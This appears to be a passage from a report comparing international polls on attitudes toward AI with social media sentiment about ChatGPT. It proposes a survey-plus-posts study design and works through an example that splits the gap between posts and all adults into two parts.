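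Other international polls differ on whether positive or negative views of AI are more common. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled. But Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, found more people concerned than excited in Pew's international survey. The polls covered different sets of countries, and Gallup's result compares positive and negative feelings, while Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern.

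Hope and nervousness can also rise together. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the global share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% gave both answers. A sentiment label that allows only one tone per post would hide such mixed views.

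The regional pattern roughly matches the tweets from 117 countries, in which people in more individualist countries were more negative about ChatGPT. China matches less well, because the Stanford report lists it among the most optimistic countries, but Weibo posts were mostly negative on several subjects and mostly neutral on work and education. However, the Weibo sample left out product news and much entertainment. Censorship may also affect what people post, and caution may affect what they tell pollsters.

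### A study that could settle more

Comparing separate groups of people can't show why their answers differ. A better study would survey people and, with their consent, read what they post. Joseph and colleagues did this for vaccines and other political subjects, and the same method could work for AI:

1. Survey a random sample of adults about AI in society, about the chatbots they use, and about what worries them most.
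2. Ask for their usernames, and compare the answers of people who agree with those of people who refuse.
3. Collect their posts from the months before the survey, so that taking part can't change what they write.
4. Label each post's stance towards the same targets as the survey questions, such as ChatGPT or AI in general.
5. Repeat the survey every few months.

The researchers could then split the gap between posts and public opinion into two parts:

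posts − all adults = (posts − posters' survey answers) + (posters' survey answers − all adults)

Suppose 60% of posts are favourable to ChatGPT, while in a survey 50% of the people who wrote them and 30% of all adults say they are favourable. Of the 30-point gap between posts and all adults, 10 points come from differences between what posters write and what they tell a pollster, errors in labelling posts, and the extra weight of people who post often. The other 20 points arise because posters are more favourable to ChatGPT than adults overall.

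Such a study would need a large sample. About 18% of American adults use X, and 9% of the accounts in the vaccine study had tweeted about vaccines. At those rates, finding 500 people who post about AI on X would take about 31,000 respondents, even if everyone with an account agreed to share it. It would be cheaper to invite people who post in r/ChatGPT and ask them Pew's questions. Volunteers might still be unusual, but posts there are public, so researchers could check whether people who accepted the invitation had been writing more favourably than people who ignored it.

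The effect of prompting respondents is easier to measure and doesn't require any posts. A pollster could randomly ask half the respondents an open question about what worries them and show the other half a list of worries that includes privacy. Because the halves are chosen at random, any difference too large to be chance would come from the list. The same survey could randomly ask some people about "AI" and others about "chatbots such as ChatGPT", which would show how much of the public's worry is about the product that so many of the posts describe.
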